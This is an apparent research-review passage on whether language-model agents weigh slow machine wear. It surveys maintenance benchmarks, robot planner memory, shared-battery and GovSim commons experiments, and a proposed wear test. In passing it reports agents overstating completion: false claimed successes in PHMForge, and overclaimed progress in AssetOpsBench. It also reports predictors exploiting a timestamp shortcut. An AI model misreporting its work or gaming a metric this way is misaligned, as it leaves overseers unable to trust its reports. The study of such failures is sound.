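To find out why Astra did better than Luna, Chen and colleagues turned each agent's finished program into a plan of a few hundred words, without code, and gave it to the other agent to carry out. They also had both agents write plans before seeing any data, using only a description of the machine and the layout of its files.

| Plan | Score when Luna carries it out | Score when Astra carries it out |
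|---|---|---|
| Astra's, after studying the data | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| Luna's, after studying the data | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| Astra's, before seeing the data | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Luna's, before seeing the data | 26.0 | 28.0 |

(The 44.2 and 31.0 come from the agents' own runs, in slightly different software from the main test.)

The plans Astra wrote before seeing the data were worth only about 1.5 points more than Luna's. The plans it wrote after studying the data were worth 5.8 points more when Luna carried them out and 12.7 more when Astra did. Astra performed at Luna's level when it used Luna's plans, and on 16 of 44 tasks its predictions were identical to Luna's. Collections of ready-made maintenance tools didn't help on average. Astra's advantage therefore seems to come from testing ideas on a particular machine's records rather than from knowing more about wear in general.

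A plan for a milling cutter shows what such a design looks like. The program has to estimate the cutter's wear after every cut from its vibration. It averages five similar formulas, one of which has the form

wear = w₀ + w₁·(a₁³ + a₂³ + … + aₙ³)^(1/4) + w₂·(1 − e^(−n/10))

Here a₁ is the vibration strength during the first cut, n is the number of cuts so far, and the program fits the three w values to cutters with known wear. A cut with twice the vibration adds eight times as much to the sum. The last term accounts for a new tool's rapid early wear, and the program never lowers its wear estimate.

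This is close to Miner's rule, with a running total that grows much faster under heavy loads. Astra had in effect built a damage state for the cutter. But a planner couldn't use it to choose between a fast cut and a slow one, because the formula takes as input the vibration from a cut the machine has already made. The planner would also need a formula that predicts vibration from cutting speed.

A predictor can also score well without tracking the machine's condition. For one dataset on a building's air-handling units, researchers had introduced faults into every unit on the same schedule. Most of the larger agents used the date and time to identify the fault. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less. A planner with such a predictor would predict the same fault on the same day however it ran the fans.

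NextUnit-Bench also gives every agent labelled records from other machines of the same kind. A new type of robot may have no such records, and even an old fleet may have few from badly worn parts. Chen and colleagues leave open how much an agent could do with few or no such records.

### Tools and the order of steps

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ready-made predictors instead of having them write their own. Its 39 tools include programs that estimate remaining life, diagnose faults and calculate the cost of a failure. Agents use them to answer 99 questions about eight classes of equipment, from bearings to batteries. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, solved 80.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6 percent. Both are older models, so current ones would probably do better.

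Without the specialised tools, Opus 4.6 completed only 25 percent. The agents that wrote programs for NextUnit-Bench were newer and had two hours for each task, which may explain why their results seem inconsistent with this one. The correct answers in *PHMForge* also come partly from the same algorithms as the tools, which makes them harder to match by any other method.

In most failures, agents made correct tool calls in the wrong order or stopped too early. For example, an agent might calculate a forecast's error before loading the right engine's records. About 23 percent of runs had steps out of order. Agents were also weak at checking results. When Li, Feng and colleagues dropped the requirement that agents measure their own prediction errors, apparent completion rose from 81.0 to 99.7 percent, but 31 percent of the claimed successes were false, with errors three to five times the permitted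 limit.

### How much five battery questions can show

One part of *PHMForge* compares how well Opus 4.6 answered 24 questions about four lithium-ion cells when given either 17 battery tools or passages that a search program retrieved from manuals and written reports on the cells. Each question came in everyday wording ("Battery 5") and in precise wording ("B0005"). A question counted as correct only if the agent got it right all three times.

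| Questions | With tools | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life, either wording | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All 24, everyday wording | 19 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| All 24, precise wording | 22 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The paper describes the first row as a collapse from 100 to 20 percent, but the drop comes from only four questions, which the agent solved with tools but not with text. If the two methods were equally good, all four differences would favor the same method one time in eight. The 95 percent confidence intervals are also very wide, about 57 to 100 percent with tools and 4 to 62 percent with text. The second row is much stronger evidence, because the methods differed on ten questions and tools did better on all ten, which would happen by chance about one time in 500.

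Tools are therefore probably better, but the comparison shows little about how well the model understands battery ageing. Remaining life has to be calculated, and the agent with retrieved text was told to write "UNKNOWN" if a number it needed was missing. Retrieval can help when it supplies better evidence. Dimidov and Frank (2026), in *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, showed models the sensor curve of a simulated jet engine next to curves from earlier engines. The models predicted remaining life more accurately when the earlier curves were similar than when they were random.

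### Answering maintenance questions from messy records

In a real plant, the records relevant to wear are spread across sensor logs, repair orders and engineering documents. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has 141 questions about four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre. The material includes 11 years of repair orders and 53 records of how parts fail, with mechanisms such as wear and erosion. A few questions concern slow damage over years, for example, whether a growing number of repairs justifies replacing a machine.

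GPT-4.1, the best model in the main comparison, completed 65 percent of the tasks when it chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, but only 38 percent when it had to plan every step in advance. The models are old, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents. Patel and colleagues also counted 122 instances in 881 recorded runs of agents reporting more progress than they had made.

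Much of the difficulty seems to be in finding and counting records. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) put the same kind of data into a database that links each machine to its sensors, faults and repairs. GPT-4 then only had to write database queries, and its pass rate on 139 of the questions rose from 65 percent to between 82 and 83 percent. Their company develops the database, so they had an interest in the result. The database didn't help with questions that required a forecast.

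### When a specialist tool is right and the model is wrong

A language-model planner would often get its wear estimate from a dedicated program, so it matters whether the model uses that program well. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven language models on faults in a simulated chemical plant. Each model first diagnosed 150 cases alone and later saw them again with a small specialist program's diagnosis.

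| Who makes the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model that sees the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between model and specialist | 92.8% |

The models changed their answers much too rarely, and would have done better by copying the specialist. In 295 cases, the specialist was right and the model's own answer was wrong, and the model failed to correct it in 140 of them. In another 99 cases, the model's own answer was right and the specialist was wrong, and the model switched to the wrong answer in only 15.

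The instructions may have encouraged that reluctance, because they described the specialist's diagnosis as a starting assumption rather than physical evidence. But telling the models how to weigh the two sources didn't close the gap. Kim also chose a specialist that made enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative. Ignoring a more accurate one would do more harm. The test concerns sudden faults, but a planner that discounted a correct wear estimate in the same way would keep running a worn part hard.

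### A fault that builds up slowly

*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested 12 models on diagnosing a simulated espresso machine that had one of nine faults. On each turn, the model named a fault, chose an action such as descaling or refilling the tank, and picked a sensor to read next. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right fault on its first attempt more than 60 percent of the time.

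The hardest fault to identify was limescale in the water circuit, the most familiar slow damage in a coffee machine. The agents needed 4.23 attempts on average, hardly better than the 5 needed by guessing and crossing off wrong answers. A failed heating element took them 1.53. McCabe and colleagues suggest that limescale is harder because it requires a longer chain of reasoning, from scale to resistance to flow to a smaller cup of coffee. Its slow build-up probably isn't the reason, because the agents saw only the machine's current readings, not its history.

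They also point out that a badly chosen action can damage an appliance and make it harder to repair. But their score counts only correct answers and the number of turns, so an agent that needlessly descaled the machine ten times would be penalized only for the extra turns.

### What robot planners keep in memory

Language models also plan for robots, but they are seldom asked about wear. A robot that works for months needs a memory that lasts between tasks, and what it stores there limits what its planner can take into account.

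In *L3M+P*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a planning system for household robots. It stores a network of facts, such as which room a person is in, which shelf a pen is on, and whether a light or tap is on. A language model updates these facts from what people tell the robot, and the robot's sensors can update them too. When someone asks for a task, the language model selects the relevant facts and specifies the goal, and a conventional planner works out the steps. In a simulated household, the system recorded 98 percent of changes correctly, and 90 percent of its plans succeeded.

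None of the facts describes the robot's own condition. The memory can record that a mug is broken, because one of the test tasks is to throw away broken objects, but it has no entry for a worn wheel or a weak battery. Designers write the list of possible facts, so they could add one. But each fact is either a relation between two things or a property that is true or false, so the memory could record "the gripper is worn" but not that the gripper has used up 72 percent of its life. To record degrees of wear, the designers would have to divide wear into classes, as the repair planners did.

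*ADM-Planner* controls a robot that collects drink cans and takes them to recycling stations while a drone looks for more. Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan (2026), in *ADM-Planner*, list what its memory holds for each can:

- an identifier and the type of can;
- its position and task status, such as "grasped" or "delivered";
- how certain the information is, when it last changed and where it came from.

A separate, permanent memory holds the map, the stations, the rules and the robot's skills. The only information the planner receives about the robot itself is its position, what it is holding and whether its last action succeeded.

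The robot's battery level and the state of its joints are missing, and one rule could hide wear. When an action fails, the memory marks the can to be checked again, so if a worn gripper dropped more cans, the failures would be recorded as problems with the cans. The memory also discounts old evidence. With the setting from the main simulation, a sighting loses about 63 percent of its weight in 18 steps. That works for tracking a can that someone may have moved, but a damage total has to count every past load at full weight.

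One of the planner's stated aims is to avoid unnecessary travel, which could reduce wheel wear as a side effect. In a physics simulation, it avoided more wasted trips to cans that had moved than a version that kept every observation did. But on successful runs, its paths were about 6 percent longer and took 12 percent more time.

*FISRF* (2026) describes a third planner of this kind, which could store notes about wear in its memory. The memory holds a record of the current attempt, written reflections on earlier failures, and general knowledge about the task. A reflection could mention that the gripper slips, but the planner would write it only after a failure.

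### Predicting wear on request and allowing for it in a plan

The benchmark agents were asked directly about the machine's condition. Good answers are evidence for the first of the four conditions, a damage state, but only when suitable records or tools are available. They are little evidence for the second, because the bearings and battery cells in these datasets had finished their tests long before any agent saw the records, so no prediction could change how they wore.

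The cost of damage gets a little more attention. In seven of the 99 questions in *PHMForge*, the agent has to weigh maintenance against failure, and Sonnet 4.5 solved three of those seven. The agent doesn't have to work out that failures are expensive, because the wording already states it.

An agent controlling the two-speed robot arm from earlier could easily predict wear when asked about it but not consider it when planning. It could correctly answer that the joint lasts 402 days at the fast speed. But if someone asked it to move as many boxes as possible this week, it could choose the fast speed without calculating how long the joint would last, because the request doesn't mention the joint and nothing will break within the week.

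Unlike a controller such as Leo's, which could only adjust motor voltages, a general agent can decide by itself to look up the joint's history and analyse it. But *PHMForge* gives some reason to doubt that it would do so reliably. Agents completed 74.6 percent of tasks when the question included the data, and 53.3 percent when they had to find the right dataset themselves. Those agents already knew that they were looking for signs of wear or faults. An agent with a delivery schedule to meet would first have to realise that wear matters, and with the memory of *L3M+P* or *ADM-Planner* it would then find no record of wear.

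## Language-model agents sharing a battery that loses capacity

The robot planners at the end of the previous section kept no record of their own wear. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents could see the health of their shared energy reserve before every choice. Each group consisted of four copies of one model. Heavy use reduced how much the reserve could hold, and the agents' instructions warned them of this. At the highest of four scarcity levels, 29 of 30 groups still emptied it.

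Most of the harm came from running out of stored energy rather than from lost capacity, and sharing the battery gave each agent less reason to save. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the agents ignored slow damage.

### How the reserve works

Each agent manages a home that has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare each day and needs 10 at night. If the agent stores the spare energy in the home's own battery, the home is still 2.75 kWh short, or 11 kWh across the group. On the first night, charge already in the home batteries covers most of this shortfall. The agent can request the missing energy from the reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible appliances. Expensive grid power covers the rest.

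The reserve starts with 30 kWh and can hold 60. A renewable source refills it every day:

refill = r · reserve · (1 − reserve/capacity)

The refill is largest when the reserve is half full, and zero when it is full or empty. With r = 0.611, the first refill is 0.611 · 30 · (1 − 30/60), or 9.17 kWh. Agents can also add their own spare energy, but 5 percent of it is lost.

Capacity depends on the reserve's health, which starts at 1 and can't fall below 0.6:

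capacity = 60 · health

health after = health before − 0.01·use − 0.03·deep discharge + recovery

Use is the energy that agents put in and take out in one round. Deep discharge is how far below 30 percent of its capacity the reserve ends the night. Both are expressed as fractions of 60 kWh. Supplying 11 kWh in a night removes about 0.11 kWh of capacity, and leaving the reserve empty removes about 0.54 kWh. During light use, the reserve regains up to 6 percent of its lost health per round.

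Each agent's goal is to keep its own home supplied for as long as the run lasts. The agents can't communicate and aren't told that a run lasts 24 rounds. They receive the reserve's current level, health, capacity and expected refill, but not its floor. They also receive no record of earlier rounds, so they can't tell whether the reserve has been rising or falling.

### Results at four levels of scarcity

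Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the refill rate r, so that the largest possible refill was above, equal to or below the 11 kWh the group lacked. They ran GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 ten times each at each level. Two extra conditions brought the total to 180 runs.

The main measure is the reserve gap, the fraction by which the reserve falls below half of its current capacity, averaged over all 24 rounds. The reserve refills fastest at half capacity. If half of capacity is 30 kWh and the reserve ends the night at 15 kWh, the gap for that round is 0.5. Rounds that end at or above half count as zero.

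| Group's shortage / largest refill | r | Largest refill | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.917 | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.667 | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.611 | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

For each model, every run at the two scarce levels had a larger gap than every run at the 1.0 level, so chance can't explain the difference. The next table compares the damage at 1.0 and 1.2. Deep-discharge stress is the sum of the reserve's nightly shortfalls below the floor.

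| Model | Capacity lost, 1.0 → 1.2 | Deep-discharge stress, 1.0 → 1.2 | Grid power bought, 1.0 → 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.5 → 4.9 kWh | 0 → 117 kWh | 1.3 → 16.8 kWh |
| Gemini | 2.7 → 6.9 kWh | 0 → 148 kWh | 6.5 → 39.7 kWh |
| Grok | 1.6 → 7.2 kWh | 0 → 202 kWh | 0.5 → 28.4 kWh |

At the scarcest level, the reserve lost 8 to 12 percent of its capacity, and at least 93 percent of the grid purchases came in the second half of the run.

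In one extra condition, the models ran with a higher reasoning-effort setting at the scarcest level. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but both increases could be due to chance. The other condition combined a fast refill with a larger shortage, and all three models still drained the reserve, with gaps of 0.63 to 0.72.

### Most of the agents hardly saved

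The agents could have saved energy fairly easily. At the scarcest level, each agent would have had to do without about 0.46 kWh a night to keep the reserve half full, and it had 3 kWh of flexible appliances it could switch off.

The published equations also show that if each agent stores all its spare energy at home and requests everything it still needs, the reserve is empty after the 14th night. Over 24 rounds, the group gets about 142 of the 254 kWh it needs from the reserve, while a group that keeps the reserve half full gets about 217. Holding back leaves the group better off in any run longer than about 16 rounds.

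Grok's agents behaved almost exactly like agents that never hold back. Never holding back gives reserve gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two scarce levels, and Grok's agents had gaps of 0.355 and 0.576. In the first 12 rounds, their requests averaged 1.11 times the largest refill, which is also the value the equations give.

GPT's agents held back a little, requesting 1.04 times the largest refill. Gemini's agents requested 1.48 times the largest refill, more than they would have needed if they had stored their spare energy at home. They probably put some of that energy into the shared reserve by day and took it back at night.

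### What "impatient optimisers" means

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents with two computed benchmarks. Both use the same reserve, and both assign a kilowatt-hour of grid power twice the cost of a kilowatt-hour saved by switching off appliances. A discount factor sets the weight of later rounds. In the common plan, one planner chooses a policy for all four homes to minimise their total cost. In self-interested planning, each home minimises its own cost, given what the others do. The table shows the reserve gaps at the two scarce levels.

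| Discount factor | Common plan | Self-interested planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 and 0 | 0.356 and 0.582 |
| 0.95 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The common plan avoids depletion at a discount factor of 0.95, so the agents could have avoided it too. Their gaps look like those of self-interested planners with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that the groups "behave like impatient optimisers". They mean this to describe how the reserve declined and say that it doesn't estimate a discount factor inside the models. Limited planning, a poor understanding of the refill or a failure to coordinate could also produce the same result.

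That caution is right, and the results support an even weaker conclusion. The self-interested benchmark at 0.90 has the same gaps as agents that never hold back, so matching it shows only that a group didn't save. A planner with a discount factor of 0.5, or an agent that didn't plan at all, would presumably match it too.

No single discount factor describes GPT or Gemini either. GPT's gaps fit a factor between 0.91 and 0.92 at both scarce levels of the main test. In the fast-refill condition, its gap was 0.630, more than three times the 0.193 that self-interested planners reach with a factor of 0.90, so matching it would require a factor below 0.90.

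The table also shows that the common plan preserves the reserve even at 0.90, so impatience alone doesn't drain it. The self-interested planners drain it because they are impatient and also share it. If the reserve is down to 15 kWh at the scarcest level and one agent leaves an extra kilowatt-hour in it, that kilowatt-hour grows to about 1.31 kWh by the next day. A sole owner would get all of it, but if four agents draw equally, the one that saved gets only 0.33 kWh.

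*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that four models, including versions of Gemini and Claude, gave more patient answers than people on a standard questionnaire. Each question offers a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Researchers use the answers to estimate a discount rate k, where a delayed sum is worth its amount divided by (1 + k·days of delay) today. The models' rates were 0.0016 to 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is equivalent to $93 to $95 today for the models and $72 for people.

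These were mostly different models, and patience about money on a questionnaire may not carry over to running a battery. There may also be no stable discount rate to measure, because *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices between sooner and later payments don't fit any consistent pattern of discounting.

### GovSim and a different way of reasoning

An older test gives more direct evidence about coordination. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, then the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, indefinitely.

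The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs and for 9.3 months on average. With most of the other models, the resource collapsed within a month or two. When the models had to choose a harvest without group discussion, they picked a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time. When each agent's memory included an added sentence stating how much everyone could take before the stock shrank, the resource lasted 4 months longer on average.

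Piatti and colleagues suggest that the agents couldn't work out the long-term effects of greedy choices. That differs from impatience, because an agent can care a lot about next year's fish and still miscalculate how many will be left.

In *Theory of Scene* (2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues used one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removed the discussions, and varied only how the agents reason. One method has each agent predict what the others will take and respond to that. The paper's own method has each agent first write down whether everyone is using the same resource and what that requires, and then take its share.

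| Method | Average survival, of 12 months | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.2 | 155 |
| Predicting the other agents | 3.9 | 207 |
| Dividing up the shared resource | 10.2 | 400 |

All the agents had the same goal of harvesting as much as possible over the long run, so the gain did not come from an instruction to value the future more.

Without the new method, agents using ordinary reasoning tended to ask for half of the resource in their first choice, so that what they left would grow back to full size. That is the right calculation for a single user, but five agents doing this ask for two and a half times what exists. They were planning for the next month but failed to allow for the other agents. Agents that predicted the others' harvests made a different mistake by expecting heavy use and taking their own share first.

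Agents could easily make the same error with the energy reserve. Comparing one agent's shortage of 2.75 kWh with an expected refill of 9.17 kWh suggests there is no problem, which would be correct if that agent were the only user. The agents gave a short written reason for each action, so reading those reasons could show how often they made this comparison.

Letting agents talk also helps, which is further evidence that coordination matters. Without discussion, GovSim agents overused the resource by 22 percent. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents harvest apples that grow back. The GPT-4 groups left more apples when they could exchange messages, though still fewer than the human groups did.

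The new method sometimes failed as well. In games of up to 120 rounds, half of its runs in one of the three scenarios had ended by round 12. Yuan and colleagues traced these collapses to single rounds in which the agents divided the whole resource instead of the half they could safely take. Single mistakes matter less with slow wear, because one rough movement uses up a tiny share of a part's life, but a small error repeated every day would do far more damage.

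### How much the experiment shows about wear

The battery can run out of energy, and it can lose capacity, but only the loss of capacity resembles wear. In this experiment, deep discharge caused most of that loss. By the health formula, at the scarcest level it removed about 3.5 kWh of capacity in the GPT runs, 4.4 in the Gemini runs and 6.1 in the Grok runs, before any recovery. The total losses were 4.9, 6.9 and 7.2 kWh, respectively.

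The lost capacity also did much less harm than the empty reserve. Losing 12 percent of capacity lowers the largest refill from 9.17 to about 8.1 kWh a day, while an empty reserve gets no refill. The agents mainly failed to protect a reserve that they could have seen shrinking if they had kept their readings. Wear in a joint is harder to see this way, because the joint can work almost normally until it is close to failure.

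The reserve gap can fail to show wear because its target is half of the current capacity. A reserve that has lost 12 percent of its capacity but stays half full has a gap of zero. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise this and report capacity loss separately. Their reserve also regains health when it rests, unlike a worn gear or a cracked mount.

The runs without scarcity, at the 1.0 level, may give the best evidence about wear. The reserve never fell below its floor in these runs, so all the lost capacity came from use, not deep discharge. Gemini's agents lost slightly more capacity than the other two models' agents, at 2.7 kWh compared with 1.5 and 1.6 kWh. If Gemini's agents were moving spare energy through the shared reserve when they could have kept it at home, they wore out the reserve for no benefit and lost 5 percent of that energy.

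No condition gives an agent its own battery, so the experiment can't show whether agents disregard later damage or are responding to having to share. An agent might mismanage a battery even if it had no one to share it with. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) asked 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fishing industry, to manage a simulated fish stock. Each had the stock to themselves, but on average they built up 60 percent too much fishing capacity and let the stock fall 15 percent below its best level. Moxnes thinks they misunderstood how the stock responds to fishing. A language model could misunderstand a battery in the same way, and only a single-agent version of the test would show it.

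The choice of models also limits these results. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, cheap versions, and models stronger than all three tested are now available. Van Erven et al. (2025) repeated the GovSim tests in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* and found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size. Gemini also improved a lot with more reasoning effort, which suggests that a stronger model could do much better on the energy reserve, though GPT and Grok didn't improve.

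## How to test whether an agent takes slow damage into account

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four agents share one battery, so their results can't separate neglect of slow damage from the effects of sharing. A simpler test would give a single agent one machine, let it choose how hard to run the machine, and change only how quickly hard use wears the machine out between one run and the next. An agent that takes damage into account should run the machine hard when hard use adds little wear and gently when it adds a lot. The figures for this proposed test are calculations, not experimental results.

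### What existing tests score

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has a language model run a startup with eight employees and $200,000 for a simulated year, and scores it on the money left at the end. The company has no machines, but one of its costs builds up much as wear does. Every completed task raises the pay of each employee who worked on it by 1 percent, so an employee who has worked on 50 tasks costs at least 50 percent more. The agent's instructions describe this rule, and it sees the total payroll every turn, so it has to weigh the cost but doesn't have to discover it. Higher pay after the year ends doesn't lower its score.

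Tests for household robots cover only sudden physical damage. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 causes of hazards, such as metal in a microwave or a phone in water, and ties each one to a single action. Before each step of the robot's plan, software checks whether that step would create a hazard. A step that scratched a pan slightly would pass the check every time, even if the robot repeated it until the pan was useless. The six kitchen hazards in *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) are visible faults that the robot can correct on the spot, such as a phone lying in the sink. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can detect individual unsafe actions.

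Research on long tasks mostly concerns the agent's own mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into seven categories, including poor planning and forgotten instructions, none of which is machine wear. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), "aging" means an agent's memory becomes less reliable as its notes pile up.

Factory tests come closer to showing whether an agent takes slow damage into account. Three of the nine production challenges in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) contain a hidden hardware fault that the agents have to diagnose. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) is probably the best starting point for a wear test. In it, an agent runs an electronics factory where the condition of the equipment affects production and repairs compete with other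 work for resources.

The software can simulate wear, but Wodecki and colleagues set it to zero in their worked examples. In their breakdown scenarios, a production line's condition drops on a fixed date or at random, regardless of how the agent has run it. Their profit formula includes cash, unpaid customer bills and unsold stock, but not the condition of the machines. With wear switched on, an agent could therefore raise its score by wearing out the machines just before the end of the run.

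As published, none of these tests measures whether an agent uses a machine more gently because use wears it out, though other benchmarks may. A designer might be able to build such a test on SimPROCESD instead, which Wodecki and colleagues also list. This simulator from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers maintenance and production policies and reports equipment condition.

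A test with a robot would need a simulator that models wear. Farag and colleagues wrote their own text-based simulator partly because the usual one for household robots has trouble representing properties such as "wet" or "expired". In the robot experiments described earlier, researchers added wear themselves, for example by running a stress calculation after each practice attempt. A test designer may have to do the same, though these cases don't show that common robot simulators lack wear models.

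### One machine with two loads

The machine earns 100 a day at normal load and 130 at high load. It fails when its damage D goes above 1. Each day at normal load adds 0.005 to D, so the machine lasts 200 days at that load. Each day at high load adds d. A planned overhaul costs 1,000 and a failure costs 3,000, and both return D to 0. Every five days, the agent sets the load for the next five days and can order an overhaul on any of those days.

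If the agent always orders the overhaul just before the machine would fail, its average income per day is

normal load: 100 − 1,000·0.005 = 95

high load: 130 − 1,000·d

The two are equal at d = 0.035, so high load is the better choice below that value and normal load above it.

| Damage per day at high load | High load, with overhauls | High load, run to failure | Normal load, with overhauls | Best choice |
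|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.02 | 110 | 70 | 95 | High load |
| d = 0.04 | 90 | 10 | 95 | Normal load |

Each day at high load adds 30 in income and 1,000·(d − 0.005) in overhaul costs, whatever the agent does on other days, so the right load is the same every day. This makes mistakes easy to spot. An agent that never orders overhauls should switch to low load at a much lower value of d, 0.015, because each machine life it uses up costs 3,000 instead of 1,000.

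### Matched runs

Two matched runs have the same instructions, earnings, costs and number of decisions, and differ only in d. The number of decisions has to match because agents make more mistakes in longer tasks. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one link at a time. Seven always succeeded with 2 links, but with 16 links none succeeded more than a third of the time.

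Those models are old and mostly small, and current ones manage far longer tasks. Even so, an agent could run the machine badly on day 300 just because it has lost track. That should happen about equally often in both runs of a pair. Mittal also found that success fell faster when the models received a shortened history, so the agent should have access to its full log.

Each version needs several runs because a language model can make different choices in the same situation. When Wodecki and colleagues had the same model run the same simulated factory twice, it made a profit of about 204,000 in one run and a loss of about 8,000 in the other. Suppose an agent chooses high load in nine of ten runs at d = 0.02 and in two of ten at d = 0.04. If d had no effect on the agent's choices, a difference that large would arise less than one time in 100.

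Two values of d are enough to test whether the agent switches. Six values, from 0.01 to 0.06 in equal steps, also show roughly where it switches. From the switch point, the tester can calculate the damage price on which the agent acts:

damage price = 30 / (switch point − 0.005)

An agent that switches at 0.035 behaves as if a whole machine life is worth 1,000, which is correct. Switching at 0.055 implies a value of 600, so the agent gives damage too little weight. Switching at 0.02 implies a value of 2,000, so the agent is too cautious.

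A low damage price could also mean that the agent gives little weight to anything that happens late. To check this, the designer can slow all damage tenfold and make overhauls and failures ten times as expensive. The long-run averages stay the same and the correct switch point becomes 0.0035, but every overhaul comes ten times later. A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 per day would switch at about 0.0365 in the original version, which is nearly correct, and at about 0.0069 in the slow version, which is almost twice the correct value.

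An agent might also become cautious just because the damage figure is higher. The designer can test for this by keeping d at 0.04 and raising the earnings at high load to 150 a day. High load then earns an average of 110 a day once overhauls are included, so an agent that weighs damage against income should go back to it.

### What the agent knows

An agent may manage wear well when it is shown the damage but badly when it has to detect the damage on its own. The designer should therefore repeat the matched runs with four levels of information about the damage.

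| The agent receives | The agent has to work out |
|---|---|
| The damage D and the amount each load adds | Which load pays better |
| The damage D alone | How much each load adds |
| Symptoms, such as vibration | How worn the machine is |
| A manual, with inspections available for 20 each | Whether wear matters here, and when to measure it |

The agent can learn d from damage readings alone by trying both loads. If each reading has a typical error of 0.02, five days at high load are enough for the agent to tell d = 0.02 from d = 0.04 about 95 percent of the time. If d = 0.04, those five days cost only 25 in lost income.

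The problem is harder because symptoms often appear late. For example, if vibration in millimetres per second is 2 + 8·D³, where D is the fraction of the machine's life used up, it rises only from 2 to 3 in the first half of that life but from 3 to 10 in the second.

The agent might learn from the manual only that high load shortens the machine's life and that an overhaul is normally due after 200 days. If it never orders an inspection, it would have to learn d from a failure, which costs 2,000 more than an overhaul.

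An agent can recognise many more hazards when it has better information. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 52.5 percent of hazards from a picture alone, and 92.5 percent when Torres-Fonseca and colleagues added a written description of the scene.

Comparing the four levels also helps locate the problem. Zhu and colleagues do this for agents' memories by first replacing the agent's search of its notes with a perfect search, then replacing the notes as well, and seeing when the answers improve. In the wear test, an agent that does well with damage readings but badly with vibration probably lacks a damage state. An agent that needs to be told how much damage each load adds has trouble linking its actions to damage. If an agent has all the information and still chooses high load at d = 0.04, the problem is how it weighs the damage.

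Testing each combination of the six damage rates and four information levels ten times takes 240 runs. In the long demonstrations by Wodecki and colleagues, each model response cost about 3 cents. At that price, a 400-day run with 80 decisions would cost a little over $2, and all 240 runs would cost about $550. Larger models would cost more.

### Ignorance, miscalculation and neglect

An agent that runs the machine too hard may not realise when the machine will fail, or it may know that but misjudge which load yields more. It may also know both and still not act on them. To find out which is true, the tester can give the agent's log to a separate copy of the same model and ask when the machine will fail at each load and which load yields more in the long run.

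The tester can ask a copy of the agent when the machine will fail and what load it should run at. These questions shouldn't go to the working agent, because they would remind it of wear. If the copy gets the failure date wrong, that suggests the agent doesn't know how the machine wears. If it gets the date right but the load wrong, that suggests it miscalculated. If the copy answers both questions correctly but the working agent still runs the machine too hard, the agent is neglecting damage it could have predicted.

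An agent could realistically neglect wear even if it can predict it. The best agents Chen and colleagues tested could often predict wear well when given good records and asked directly. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues gave the same scenes to two copies of each model. One copy looked for hazards, and the other did a household task and was supposed to deal with any hazards on the way. When the scenes were described in writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5 percent of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1 percent. For trip hazards, the figures were 76.5 and 11.8 percent.

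Part of that gap may arise because the right corrective action is hard to find. In the wear test, the agent only has to choose the lower load, so a similar gap would be stronger evidence that it neglects wear.

He et al. found that some agents wrote down a problem but did nothing about it. Grok 4.20 noted that its money would last only another month. Later, with six days' money left, it accepted a job from a client whose earlier jobs had all failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time but accepted four on the next turn.

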